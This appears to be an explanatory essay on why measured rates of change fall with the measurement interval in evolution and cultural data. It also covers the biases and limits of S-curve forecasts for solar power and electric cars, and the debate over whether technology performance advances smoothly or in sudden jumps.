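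This test shows that the amount of change in body size hardly depends on the interval, but it can't show why. In the model of stasis, the difference between two samples is the difference between two random amounts. O'Meara and Beaulieu's measurement error has the same form, so a species whose size fluctuated around a fixed average would produce the same curve as a species of constant size measured with error. O'Meara and Beaulieu tried to estimate the noise from cases where the data contain several rates for the same interval, and found that the spread was typically 59% of the average. But they acknowledge that this figure doesn't separate error from natural variation. Their conclusion that error causes the pattern therefore goes beyond what the shuffling test shows.

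### Six datasets and a control without evolution

De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed six published datasets and plotted both the rate and the amount of change against the time interval. Rates fell as the interval lengthened in all six, but the amount of change followed no common pattern. In 5,392 records of vertebrate body size, the slope for rates was −1.02, and the amount of change was largely unrelated to time except over the longest intervals. By contrast, fossil groups accumulated new genera over time, and the slope for their rates was only −0.24.

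The most revealing dataset contained 302 changes that took less than one generation, mostly in harvested fish. These can't be evolution from one generation to the next, and probably reflect the effects of the environment on growth or the removal of some animals and not others. Yet the rates were still lower over longer intervals. De Lisle and Svensson found a slope of −0.83, which was not statistically distinguishable from −1.

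They also worked out how much of the pattern comes from the intervals alone. Covariance measures how closely two quantities vary together, and the covariance of rate and time splits into two parts:

Cov(log(d/t), log t) = Cov(log d, log t) − Var(log t)

The last term, the variance of the intervals, depends only on what researchers happened to study. It explained 99.5% of the differences between the six datasets in how rate and time vary together. The part that involves evolutionary change explained 10.6% when tested alone, which was not statistically significant.

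The 99.5% is weaker evidence than it seems. Each dataset contributes a single point, and without the body-size data the share falls to 39%. A dataset with a wider range of intervals also tends to have a larger covariance for purely arithmetic reasons. The plots of change against time are better evidence because they show directly that change builds up in some datasets and not in others.

De Lisle and Svensson used the body-size data to test Hansen's proposal that evolution has three distinct but connected modes. Under this proposal, the slope should be near zero over short intervals, −1 over intermediate ones, and −1/2 over the longest. When they fitted a line with two breaks, the three slopes were −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, all significantly different from Hansen's values. Lines with more breaks fitted better still, up to a maximum of seven, even after a penalty for complexity. They concluded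 that there was no strong evidence for three modes.

The steepest slope falls in the middle, as Hansen predicted, but the shallowest is at the longest intervals, not the shortest as he expected. The test therefore counts against his particular scheme, but not against the broader idea that the relation changes with time scale. The seven breaks in the line are hard to interpret as dividing eight kinds of evolution, because the data mix thousands of measurements from unrelated lineages, and a program that is free to add breaks to such a mixture will keep adding them. A slope also does not identify a process. In De Lisle and Svensson's simulations, random genetic drift gave a slope of about −1/2, but natural selection that kept a population close to a randomly moving optimum could give the same slope.

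### Missing fossils

Rates can also appear to fall with time even when they are not calculated by dividing by time. In *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, Reijenga and Close (2025) studied how often genera of marine animals arose and died out over the last 539 million years. They used 245 orders, which are larger groups containing many genera, and counted events per geological interval instead of per million years.

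The traditional method estimates rates from the first and last known fossils of each genus. With this method, short-lived orders had much higher rates, and the correlation between the logarithms of rate and duration was −0.52 for both origins and extinctions. Reijenga and Close then used a method that corrects for genera missing from the record. The correlation weakened to −0.16 for origins and −0.11 for extinctions, and the extinction correlation was not statistically significant.

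A simulation showed how gaps in the fossil record could have this effect. It kept 1,000 species alive at a time and replaced 30% of them with new ones at the end of each interval. When every species left fossils, a group's rate did not depend on how long it lasted. When each species had only a 50% chance of turning up in a given interval, the traditional method made short-lived groups look faster. Reijenga and Close suspect that such groups have too few chances to leave fossils, so false origins and extinctions make up more of their record.

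Studies of living species have a related problem. Young groups that grew slowly have often died out or are too small to include, so the young groups in the data are mostly fast-growing ones.

### What may still be biological

Harmon and colleagues agree that errors explain part of the pattern, but they think another part comes from real processes that the usual models leave out. They reject the simplest biological explanation, that evolution is speeding up toward the present, because fossils also show high rates over short intervals that ended long ago.

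They find bursts more plausible. If a lineage does all its changing in 1% of its existence, an interval inside the burst will show 100 times the average rate, while a long interval will average the burst with the quiet time around it. Harmon and colleagues note that rates over short intervals vary widely, as they should if evolution is often fast but not always. DNA can also seem to evolve faster over short intervals because two recently separated populations differ partly in harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. These differences are real but will not last.

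Rolland, Henao-Diaz and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual and empirical bridges between micro- and macroevolution*, list the apparent acceleration of evolution toward the present among four unsolved questions in evolutionary biology. The biological explanations they consider include limits on how far a trait can change, and selection that keeps changing direction, which produces visible change from year to year but averages out in fossils. They want researchers to measure how much each bias and each biological process contributes, which nobody has yet done across all the kinds of data.

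Hunt had evidence against a purely statistical explanation much earlier. In *Rates of phenotypic evolution* (2007), he used a measure based on the size of a random walk's steps, which should not depend on the interval if a trait follows a random walk. The measure still fell as the interval grew in a large set of fossil series, so the traits had moved less over long periods than expected from their short-term changes. He attributed this to selection that keeps traits near an optimum, or to some other conservative process. Constant measurement error would also inflate the measure over short intervals, so the strength of the result depends on how well he removed that error.

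Much of this is compatible with the arithmetic. Stasis produces a slope of −1, and stasis needs a biological explanation. But the slope alone is not evidence that evolution sped up, or that different processes govern change over centuries and over millions of years.

### Comparing equal intervals

The same problem can affect any series whose early points are far apart and whose recent points are close together. Suppose a record has one value every 10,000 years until 10,000 years ago, and one every 100 years since then. If the quantity has followed the same random walk throughout, its recent rates of change will be about ten times as high as its early ones, and a chart of those rates will show a sudden acceleration where the spacing changes.

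Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of human-made objects such as projectile points, pots and houses. These rates also fell as the measurement interval grew. Older objects tend to be measured over longer intervals because fewer of them survive. Perreault concluded that these two patterns at least partly explain why material culture seems to change faster in recent periods.

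One remedy is to plot the amount of change against time instead of calculating rates. Another is to compare rates over equal intervals, if necessary by thinning out the recent data until they are as sparse as the early data. O'Meara and Beaulieu cite a study of bird extinctions that used a moving window of 100 years and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate at present. However, a record thinned to one point per 10,000 years can only show whether the last 10,000 years were unusual compared with earlier periods of the same length, not whether the distant past also had fast centuries.

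The correction matters most for quantities that go up and down, because their movements cancel over long intervals. If a quantity grows at a steady rate, the length of the interval doesn't affect the measured rate. World output has both long-run growth and reversals, and its early estimates are often centuries or more apart.

Some differences remain after the correction. Perreault also compared the objects' rates of change with 503 rates from animals, after adjusting both to the same interval. A typical dimension changed by 2.2% in the objects and 1.4% in the animals over one year, and by 42% and 6% over 1,000 years.

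## Solar power and electric cars: forecasting with S-curves

Verhulst's curve attracted little attention until 1920, when the American researchers Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed arrived at the same formula while modeling the population of the United States. They fitted it to the censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got an upper limit of about 197 million, with the inflection point in 1914. The forecast did well for three decades, giving 148.7 million for 1950, when the census counted 150.7 million. But by then a baby boom was under way. The population passed 197 million in the 1960s and had reached 331 million by 2020.

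Pearl and Reed's forecast failed because birth rates changed and the limit turned out not to be fixed, not because growth had barely begun. By 1950 the country was already three quarters of the way to the supposed limit. S-curve forecasts of technologies can fail in the same way, but they also have a second problem, because people usually want them long before the curve reaches its middle.

### From populations to products

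In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied the logistic curve to hybrid corn, a high-yielding seed that American farmers had begun to plant in the 1930s. For each region he estimated when adoption began, how fast it spread, and what share of the corn land it would eventually reach. He explained the regional differences in speed and final share mainly by profit. Both were higher where hybrid seed raised farmers' earnings more.

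John Fisher and Robert Pry, who worked at General Electric, published a simpler method in 1971. They looked at new products that replace an old one doing the same job, such as margarine replacing butter, and they assumed that a replacement that has got properly started will run to completion. The upper limit is then 100% of the market. If f is the new product's share, a logistic curve gives

ln(f/(1 − f)) = r(t − t₀)

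Because the ratio of full to free grows at a constant rate, its natural logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. On this scale, a share of 1% becomes −4.6, 10% becomes −2.2, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 2.2. Forecasters could plot a few early shares, draw a straight line through them and read off the date of the takeover. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/r years, where r is the ratio's annual growth rate, or ten years if r is 0.44.

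Several mechanisms can produce an S-curve. Pearl and Reed assumed that a population's growth slows as it runs out of room, and Fisher and Pry assumed that a new product's growth slows as fewer customers remain to be won from the old one. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) describes "epidemic" models, in which information spreads from users to potential users. Adoption is slow at first because few people can pass the information on, and slows again when few are left to hear it.

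A falling price can produce an S-curve even if buyers don't copy one another. Incomes differ, so each price cut lets more people afford the product, and the largest group joins when people with middle incomes can afford it. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) lists this explanation alongside another, in which early adopters first try out competing alternatives and everyone else then copies their choice.

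These accounts lead to different forecasts. If price drives adoption, the curve should stall when the price stops falling, but if the spread of news drives it, adoption can continue at a constant price. Adoption figures alone are rarely enough to identify the mechanism.

### Why the upper limit is hard to estimate early

Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, but one will level off at 100 and the other at 1,000. The table shows how large each one is by the time pure exponential growth would have reached a given level.

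| Pure exponential growth | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.81 | 4.98 | 3% |
| 20 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 14% |
| 50 | 33.6 | 47.7 | 30% |
| 100 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 45% |

In the first row, the limits differ by a factor of ten but the curves differ by 3%, which is less than the ordinary error in most adoption data. In practice the gap is even harder to see, because forecasters have to estimate the growth rate from the same data. If the technology with the lower limit grows at 30.7% instead of 30%, the two curves agree at the start and at the level of 5, and differ by at most 0.7% in between.

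More precise data would help only if the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues showed in 2021 that early data from other S-curves can contain no information about their limit. For example, a technology could grow at its full rate until it reaches half of its limit and only then begin to slow. Its growth up to that point would be exactly exponential, so even perfect measurements could not show where it will stop. Sandberg and colleagues also found that the estimated inflection point in a simulated epidemic stayed near the date of the forecast until the real inflection point occurred.

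Sandberg and colleagues listed forecasts that had failed in this way. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasts put the peak in the near future, but production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide in total. By the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

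### A bias toward low limits, and a correction

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves by 2007, when he warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that every fitting program tends to make the curve flatten too early and too low. He recommended fitting the data several times with different weights on the points and keeping the highest limit, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years.

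Wagenvoort (2026) measured this bias in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. He or she generated 10,000 artificial series from a logistic curve with a known limit, added random noise, and fitted a curve to the 50 yearly values before a chosen cut-off. When the series had reached 5% of the limit, the typical fit put the limit at only 40% of its true value and the inflection point 7 years ahead instead of 10. The bias faded only once the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve.

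Those estimates came from a fitting method matched to the type of noise. The more common method, which minimizes squared errors in the raw values, was less biased at 5%, but its estimates varied far more, which makes it unreliable for forecasting from early data. The middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true limit, compared with 0.2 to 0.55 times for the matched method.

Wagenvoort's correction relies on the fact that early fits get the growth rate and the amount of noise about right even when the limit is far off. Wagenvoort fits the real series and keeps those two estimates, then generates many artificial S-curves with the same growth rate and noise but a known limit. Cutting these curves off at different stages and fitting each one shows how far off a fit typically is at each stage. To find the stage the real series has reached, Wagenvoort looks for artificial series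 whose fitted inflection point is the same distance from their last observation.

If fits at that stage give 40% of the true limit on average, and the fit to the real data gives a limit of 1,000, the corrected limit is 1,000/0.4, or 2,500. The growth rate and inflection point are then re-estimated with the new limit. In simulations cut off at 5%, the typical corrected estimate matched the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times that value.

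The thesis uses S-curves to forecast the growth of solar power and electric cars, and compares the forecasts with the International Energy Agency's (IEA) pathway to net-zero emissions by 2050.

| | 2024 | Corrected forecast for 2030 | IEA net-zero pathway, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | 1,852 GW | 9,035 GW | 6,699 GW |
| Electric share of new car sales | about 20% | about 70% | 65% |
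| Electric share of all cars | about 5% | over 25% | 22% |

These forecasts are much less reliable than the simulation results. The solar series has about five times as much noise as the main simulations, and the correction already worked less well at twice the main simulations' noise level. The electric car series have only 15 yearly values each. Wagenvoort presents the figures as a demonstration of the method.

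Norway's experience is one check on the car forecast. Electric cars rose from 22% to 80% of sales there between 2015 and 2021, which on Fisher and Pry's line is a rise of 0.44 a year. Going from 20% to 70% worldwide by 2030 would take 0.37 a year, so the whole world would have to move at more than four fifths of the pace of a rich country with unusually generous subsidies. Norway has sustained such a pace, but it would be demanding for the whole world, and some governments have since weakened their support for electric cars. The United States ended its federal tax credit for them in September 2025.

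### One shape for 120 technologies

Another way to learn about the limit is to look at technologies that have already reached theirs. For the second part of the thesis, Wagenvoort and three colleagues collected 1,362 historical series and kept 120, ranging from twelfth-century monasteries to canals and mobile phones. They then looked for one shape that would fit them all, using a more flexible version of the logistic equation:

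dN/dt = rN(1 − (N/K)^β)

The extra parameter, β, controls the curve's symmetry. With β = 1 the curve is logistic, and as β approaches zero, with the growth rate rescaled, it becomes the Gompertz curve. A value of about 2/3 worked best overall. It puts the inflection point at 46% of the limit, so growth slows down more gradually than it sped up.

The main difference from the logistic curve is that the relative growth rate starts to fall sooner. At 10% of the limit, a logistic curve's relative growth rate is still 90% of its initial value, while this curve's is 78%. At half the limit, the figures are 50% and 37%.

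After Wagenvoort rescaled all 120 series to the same limit, growth rate and midpoint, this single curve explained 93% of the variation among them. The selection of the data contributed to this impressive fit. The team kept only series that had reached at least 80% of their estimated limit, cut off periods of decline, and removed outliers and poor-quality series. The remaining series track technologies that succeeded, and they look like S-curves. A looser selection of 154 series gave similar results, but neither selection can show how often a promising technology stalls at a tenth of its expected size.

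The same caution applies to the finding that more recent technologies have spread faster. The data include only technologies that have reached 80% of their limit, so slow ones that started recently are missing, much as young, slow-growing groups of animals are missing from counts of living species.

The team tested the method by fitting each series up to a certain point and comparing the forecast with what happened next. They used Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible limits, growth rates and noise levels and narrow it as data come in. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its final level were typically within a factor of two of the truth, even decades ahead. The curve with β = 2/3 was more accurate than the logistic curve at every forecast horizon, and the Gompertz curve's forecasts were systematically too low.

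The forecast ranges were at first too narrow, so the team widened them until they contained about the right proportion of actual outcomes. Leaving out any one technology barely changed the amount of widening, but that amount, like β, still comes from the same 120 successes.

### Solar and wind power in 2050

The thesis measures solar and wind output in petawatt-hours (PWh) of useful energy a year. Useful energy is what remains after losses in power lines and appliances, and one PWh is a trillion kilowatt-hours. The world generated 31 PWh of electricity in 2024. Solar supplied 1.9 PWh of useful energy that year, and wind slightly over 2.

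The median forecast for 2050 is about 80 PWh for solar (90% range 13 to 470) and about 5 PWh for wind (4 to 17). Eighty PWh is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Solar's forecast is much higher because wind's growth has begun to slow and solar's has not. Wagenvoort estimates that wind has reached 43% of its eventual level (range 12 to 63%) and solar only 2.2% (0.3 to 14%).

The solar forecast of 80 PWh in 2050 assumes that growth will slow sharply. Solar output has grown by about 37% a year on average. If that continued, output would reach roughly 7,000 PWh in 2050, more than 200 times the world's present electricity generation. Reaching 80 PWh requires average growth of only about 15% a year. Almost everyone expects solar growth to slow, but they disagree about when.

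The historical data can't settle whether solar's limit is near 86 PWh or near 14 PWh. If the limit is near 86 PWh, solar is at 2.2% of it, and on Wagenvoort's curve it should now be growing at about 92% of its initial rate. If the limit is near 14 PWh, solar is at 14% of it and should be growing at about 73% of its initial rate. With an initial continuous growth rate of 32% a year, those rates are 29% and 23%. But solar's growth rate typically swings by about 19 percentage points from one year to the next, so it would take many years of data to tell the two limits apart.

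The estimate of solar's limit therefore depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Wagenvoort says it comes from the pattern across other technologies, since solar itself shows no sign of saturation. With a deliberately pessimistic starting range, the median falls to 63 PWh, and when the model allows for energy demand growing by 2% a year, it falls to about 60 PWh. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, raises the median slightly and cuts the top of the range by more than a third.

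| Solar in 2050 | Useful energy, PWh a year |
|---|---|
| Output in 2024, for comparison | 1.9 |
| Wagenvoort, main forecast | 80 (13 to 470) |
| Wagenvoort, pessimistic start | 63 |
| Wagenvoort, with 2% annual growth in demand | about 60 |
| Wagenvoort and colleagues, later version | about 85 (18 to 290) |
| IEA net-zero pathway | about 28 |
| Typical IPCC scenario | 7.7 |

The IEA's pathway has 24.2 terawatts of solar capacity in 2050, which comes to about 28 PWh at the thesis's conversion rate. The last row covers 1,837 scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collected for its sixth assessment report. Even the most optimistic scenarios are near the bottom of the forecast range for solar. For wind, the typical IPCC scenario is higher than the forecast.

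### The record of official scenarios

Official scenarios for solar power have long been too low. The main scenario in the IEA's 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that figure early in 2015 and had about 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2024, on a broader count than the 1,852 in the earlier table. The IEA has also repeatedly raised its projections for electric cars.

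The agency's scenarios are descriptions of what would follow from stated assumptions, not forecasts with probabilities attached. They often assume that governments carry out the policies they have already announced, so a new subsidy can make a scenario wrong without any error in the modelling. But if policy changes were the whole explanation, some of the errors should have gone the other way, and for solar they almost never did.

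Wagenvoort suggests that the low bias of early S-curve fits helps to explain these errors. That bias probably explains the errors of people who fit S-curves, but the IEA and the IPCC's modellers mostly use large models of the energy system, with assumed costs and policies and often with explicit caps on how fast renewables can grow, so their errors need a different explanation. The third part of the thesis points to those caps. Of 1,189 IPCC scenarios that it compared with the forecasts, only 337 kept the combined share of solar and wind within the forecasts' 95% range up to 2070, and most of the others had too little solar.

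The forecasts have not yet been tested in the same way, because their data end in 2024 and they mostly concern the 2030s and 2040s. The thesis also includes a simpler exercise that people can check sooner, which estimates when solar will reach the IEA's 2050 level. The curve reaches that level in 2049 if solar's limit is 26 terawatts, and in 2039 if the limit is 40 terawatts. When Wagenvoort tried this exercise on past technologies, the predicted dates were usually a few years too late.

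### Stocks, additions and shares

Some disputes about solar arise because people fit curves to different quantities. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that problems with S-curves usually come from how people read them, and sorts the errors into six types: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. Most importantly, cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares are different quantities, so a curve fitted to one doesn't apply to the others.

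In 2024 electric cars made up about 20% of new car sales but only 5% of the cars on the road, because most people keep a car for many years. On the 2030 forecast, they would make up well over half of sales but only a quarter of the cars on the road. Their share of sales would be starting to level off, while their share of cars on the road, which matters to electricity companies planning for charging, would be rising faster.

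Annual additions can mislead in the opposite direction. If the stock of solar panels follows a logistic curve, additions peak when the stock reaches half its limit and then fall, even though the stock will still double. If additions instead levelled off at 1,000 gigawatts a year from now on, and panels lasted 30 years, the stock would keep growing for decades and settle at 30,000 gigawatts, more than the IEA's net-zero pathway requires in 2050. A headline that solar installations have stopped growing could be true in that world, but many readers would take it to mean that solar had failed.

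Wagenvoort's own results differ in the same way. In absolute output, the median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 16 times that for wind. When the same method is applied to each technology's share of total useful energy, it gives solar a little over 50% and wind about 10%, a ratio of about five. The two versions handle growth in total energy demand differently. Neither ratio is a calculation error, but anyone quoting one should say which quantity it describes.

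Tankwa also warns that words such as "accelerating" mean different things when applied to levels, logarithms and growth rates. Under the median forecast, the energy solar adds each year would rise for a long time while its percentage growth rate fell from the start, so an analyst could correctly describe solar as either speeding up or slowing down.

### Steady growth in individual countries

National data provide the most direct challenge to S-curve forecasts of renewables. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) found that wind and solar power depart from the ideal S-curve. Growth in a country is erratic at first, then takes off and accelerates briefly, but stops accelerating when the technology supplies only about 3% of the country's electricity. A logistic curve that levels off at 50% or more would still be growing almost exponentially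 at 3%.

A long phase of steady growth follows, with occasional accelerations and slowdowns. According to the same paper, growth in this phase is slower than in the first peak, typically around 0.7 percentage points of electricity generation a year, with large differences between countries. At that rate, a country would need 67 years to go from 3% to 50%. In forecasts made from past data, the team's measures of these phases did better than fitted S-curves.

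If Jakhmola and colleagues are right, solar is unlikely to provide half of the world's useful energy by 2050. Growth can still accelerate worldwide while it is steady in each country, as long as new countries keep taking off, so the global series can look like the early part of an S-curve. Once most large countries are past takeoff, world solar power should grow by about the same amount each year if Jakhmola and colleagues are right, and by increasing amounts if Wagenvoort is.

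This may be because these technologies depend on policy. Jewell, Cherp and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action*, note that backlash, policy reversals and systemic barriers often hold growth back. Wagenvoort's forecasts account for such events only as the kind of noise that also affected past technologies.

### Is the solar boom a regime change?

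Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank that argues for a fast energy transition, says such technologies grow "gradually, then suddenly". Solar output looks that way when plotted on a linear axis. At 37% growth a year, output doubles about every 2.2 years, so at any point about half of it was added in the previous 2.2 years and almost all of it in the previous decade.

Solar's growth does not look sudden on a logarithmic axis. Wagenvoort compared solar output with a straight line on that axis and found that the data move above and below the line in slow waves, but over several decades never leave it for good. There is no date at which solar started to behave differently, and the apparent explosion comes from plotting output on a linear scale. If the estimate of 2.2% is anywhere near right, solar is also still close to the beginning of its S-curve, not in the middle.

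The answer may be different for the electricity system. After decades of supplying a negligible share, solar now supplies enough to change which power stations run at midday and what they earn. The process that sets electricity prices can change permanently even if solar keeps growing as before. Any regime change would therefore be in the electricity system, and tests for it would need data on that system, such as prices, rather than on solar output.

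The steady growth also has a plausible cause. *Harnessing the Power of S-Curves*, a report from the American clean-energy institute RMI, attributes S-curves to feedbacks such as learning and economies of scale. Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, a pattern called a performance curve, and cheaper panels sell in greater numbers. This feedback explains the fast growth much better than it explains the limit, which will depend on things like storage, grids, land and demand.

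### Natural law or regularity

Modis holds that logistic growth is a law of nature. It needs something that can multiply, which he calls a species, and a limited niche in which it competes. Given these, he writes, "No niche in nature was ever left partially completed under natural circumstances." Natural circumstances are the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. If competitors launched powerful new products during that time, the forecast already accounts for another such launch, but not for a nuclear war.

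This is a sensible rule for when to trust an extrapolation, and Modis supports it with error estimates. If the data cover half the curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the actual limit should be within 20% of the forecast in 95% of cases. His Nobel forecast missed by 18%, which he counts as bad luck within the expected error.

The law's weakness is that the forecaster must first choose the species and the niche, which are often clear only afterwards. Modis concedes that this choice takes judgement. He thought an S-curve suited the Soviet Union better than the United States, because immigrants kept changing what the United States was. He also showed that fitting Microsoft's quarterly revenue gives a very different forecast from fitting its cumulative revenue, and that the choice between them depends on whether one thinks the company is a passing phenomenon.

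Tankwa replies that S-curves are empirical regularities. They summarize what many technologies have done and provide a useful benchmark, but they do not cause anything, and treating them as laws can make a contested political process seem inevitable. Competition theory supports this view. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* cites an argument by the economist Stan Metcalfe that the S-curve describes the special case of two competing technologies. With three or more, a technology can rise, then stall and shrink as a better rival arrives.

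Nuclear power did something close to this. Its share of the world's electricity climbed quickly from the 1960s, peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. One could say that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were not natural circumstances, or that 17% was the size of the niche all along. Either explanation would make nuclear power consistent with the law, but someone fitting a curve to it in 1975 could not have used either one.

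## Sudden jumps in the performance of technologies

Forecasts for solar power and electric cars are mostly about how widely people will use them, but other forecasts are about performance, such as how fast aircraft will fly or how much a disk drive will hold. In 1986 Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, argued in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* that performance follows S-curves too. A technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a physical limit, until a rival with a higher limit overtakes it. A long record of performance would then be a chain of S-curves, with an upheaval in the industry each time one technology overtakes another.

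### One S-curve after another

Foster plotted a technology's performance against the work and money that researchers had put into it. Early effort brings many failures and little progress. Progress speeds up once researchers learn what works, then slows near the technology's limit, where each further gain takes more effort. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Foster gives the example of sailing ships, which the power of the wind limits however well people build them. Foster thought that established firms tend to keep investing in small gains near the top of the old curve while newcomers climb the new one, which gives the newcomers the advantage that his title refers to.

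Most long-run performance data are plotted against time, which can make progress look like a jump when research spending is high. Suppose a technology needs $100 million of research to get from 10% to 90% of its performance limit. This takes ten years at $10 million a year and two years at $50 million a year. The second case would look like a sudden jump on a graph against time, although each dollar bought the same progress in both.

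The MIT lecture presents the S-curve as a way to raise questions, such as which performance measure to plot, and describes it as "not a magic forecasting tool". Clayton Christensen, later known for his theory of disruptive innovation, tested the curve on disk drives in two 1992 papers. The first covered components such as recording heads and, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, showed that the S-curve applies better to a whole industry than to a single firm. One company's progress can level off while its competitors keep improving the same component, so its plateau is poor evidence of a physical limit.

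In the second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers had the advantage only in architectural innovation (combining components in a new way, as in a smaller drive), not in improving the components themselves. The smaller drives at first held far less than the larger ones. They sold to makers of smaller computers, who cared more about size, and only later held enough for everyone else, so someone watching for the capacity curves to cross would have noticed the newcomers too late.

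### Discontinuities and dominant designs

The organizational researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson described technological change in terms much closer to the fossil theory. In 1986 they argued from the histories of cement, airlines and minicomputers that long periods of small improvements are interrupted by rare discontinuities, large advances that can make a firm's existing skills worthless. In 1990 they described a cycle in which a discontinuity leads rival designs to compete until one becomes dominant, and firms then improve that design in small steps until the next discontinuity.

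The economic historian Joel Mokyr borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" in 1990. He separated rare "macroinventions", which have no clear precedent, from the many "microinventions" that improve and adapt them. He stressed that macroinventions would have had little economic effect without the microinventions that followed, so a technology may bring most of its benefits during periods with few breakthroughs.

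Under Foster's theory, a technology has one period of rapid improvement. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this on 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance rose in steps separated by periods of little improvement, rather than along a single S-curve. Sood and Tellis have used lighting as an example. Gas-discharge lamps, which include fluorescent tubes, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. An S-curve fitted during the stagnation would have put the upper limit of gas discharge's performance at the plateau.

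In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern of sudden jumps into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They compared it with eight other models, including the Gompertz curve and Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), and reported that it forecast better than the traditional methods.

A much simpler version of the idea shows why plateaus are hard to interpret. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance each year of improving by 60% and otherwise stays the same. It will improve by about 10% a year in the long run, but it will have no improvement in about one in nine ten-year periods (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A ten-year plateau would therefore be weak evidence that the technology had reached its limit. A twenty-year plateau would be fairly strong evidence, because the chance of one is only about one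 in ninety if the technology can still improve.

### Smooth performance, sudden switching

People can also suddenly abandon one technology for another when both have improved only gradually. *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* (1999), by Christoph Loch and Bernardo Huberman, shows how this can happen. In the model, an old and a new technology both improve in small steps, and users repeatedly choose between them with imperfect knowledge of how well each performs. Each technology is also more useful when more people use it, as with a telephone network or a file format.

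In a simplified example with made-up numbers, an old technology starts at 100 points of performance and gains 2 a year, while a new one starts at 80 and gains 5. Each also gives its users a bonus of up to 30 points, proportional to the share of people using it. The new technology performs as well as the old one after about 7 years. But if everyone still uses the old one, a single person who switches loses the whole bonus, so switching isn't worthwhile until the new technology leads by 30 points, after about 17 years.

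At that point each person who switches makes the old technology less useful and the new one more useful, so the rest soon follow. Once everyone has switched, the new technology has the bonus and is 60 points more useful to each person than the old one. Neither technology's performance line bends near year 17.

Chance can make users switch earlier. If the new technology leads by 15 points, it is the better choice for everyone once a quarter of users have switched. Some of those users may have switched because they overestimated it. In Loch and Huberman's model, users can even adopt the new technology before it performs as well as the old one, if resistance to switching is low. If resistance is high, they adopt it later, and a better technology may never spread widely.

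An S-curve fitted to market share would do badly here, because the share stays near zero for years while the performance gap that will eventually matter keeps growing. A sudden rise in use is also poor evidence of a technological breakthrough.

### Electronic components, year by year

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured the steps themselves on a much larger scale, combining 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two distributors of electronic components, DigiKey and Mouser. They define a capability as one numerical property of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips.

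The value of each capability in a given year is the 99th percentile of that year's products, or the 1st percentile where lower is better. The frontier in any year is the best of these values so far, so it can't get worse. A year counts as a substantial advance if the frontier improves by more than 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.26. Advances in consecutive years count as one episode.

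M'Hamdi and Jeong picked 29 capabilities by hand and found that 49 of 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain made up an average of 79.3% of the total improvement, measured in logarithms.

Steady progress would not give these results. A capability that improved by 30% every year would have one long episode, and the first year of any window would account for exactly a third of the gain. One that improved by 20% every year would have no episodes. So progress in these components was uneven, but this could be due to rare advances scattered at random, without any long-term pattern of stability and upheaval.

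A rough calculation suggests that rare, unconnected advances are enough to explain the two headline figures. In a wider set of 204 capabilities from the same catalogues, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations (11%) were advances. If every year had an 11% chance of an advance, regardless of the year before, 89% of episodes would last one year. If the advances were also equal in size, with no progress in between, the first would supply on average 89% of the improvement in a three-year window. Both reported figures are lower. The comparison is only approximate, because the 29 chosen capabilities may advance more or less often than the wider set. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that establishing a mechanism of punctuated equilibrium would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

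Measuring the frontier by the 99th percentile also makes progress look more sudden. A year needs at least 40 products to be included, and with only 40 the 99th percentile depends mostly on the best one. Suppose the best product typically improves by 10% a year, and one year an unusual product comes out 35% ahead of that trend. The frontier jumps by almost 50%, then stays flat for three years while the trend catches up. Those four years look like a burst followed by stasis, although all but one product followed a steady trend.

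Yearly data don't show how an advance happened within the year, and missing years can make steady growth look like a sudden advance. If two years in a row have too few products, the next gain covers three years. Growth of 9% a year is too slow to count as an advance in any single year, but over three years it compounds to a factor of 1.30, which the method would record as a single advance.

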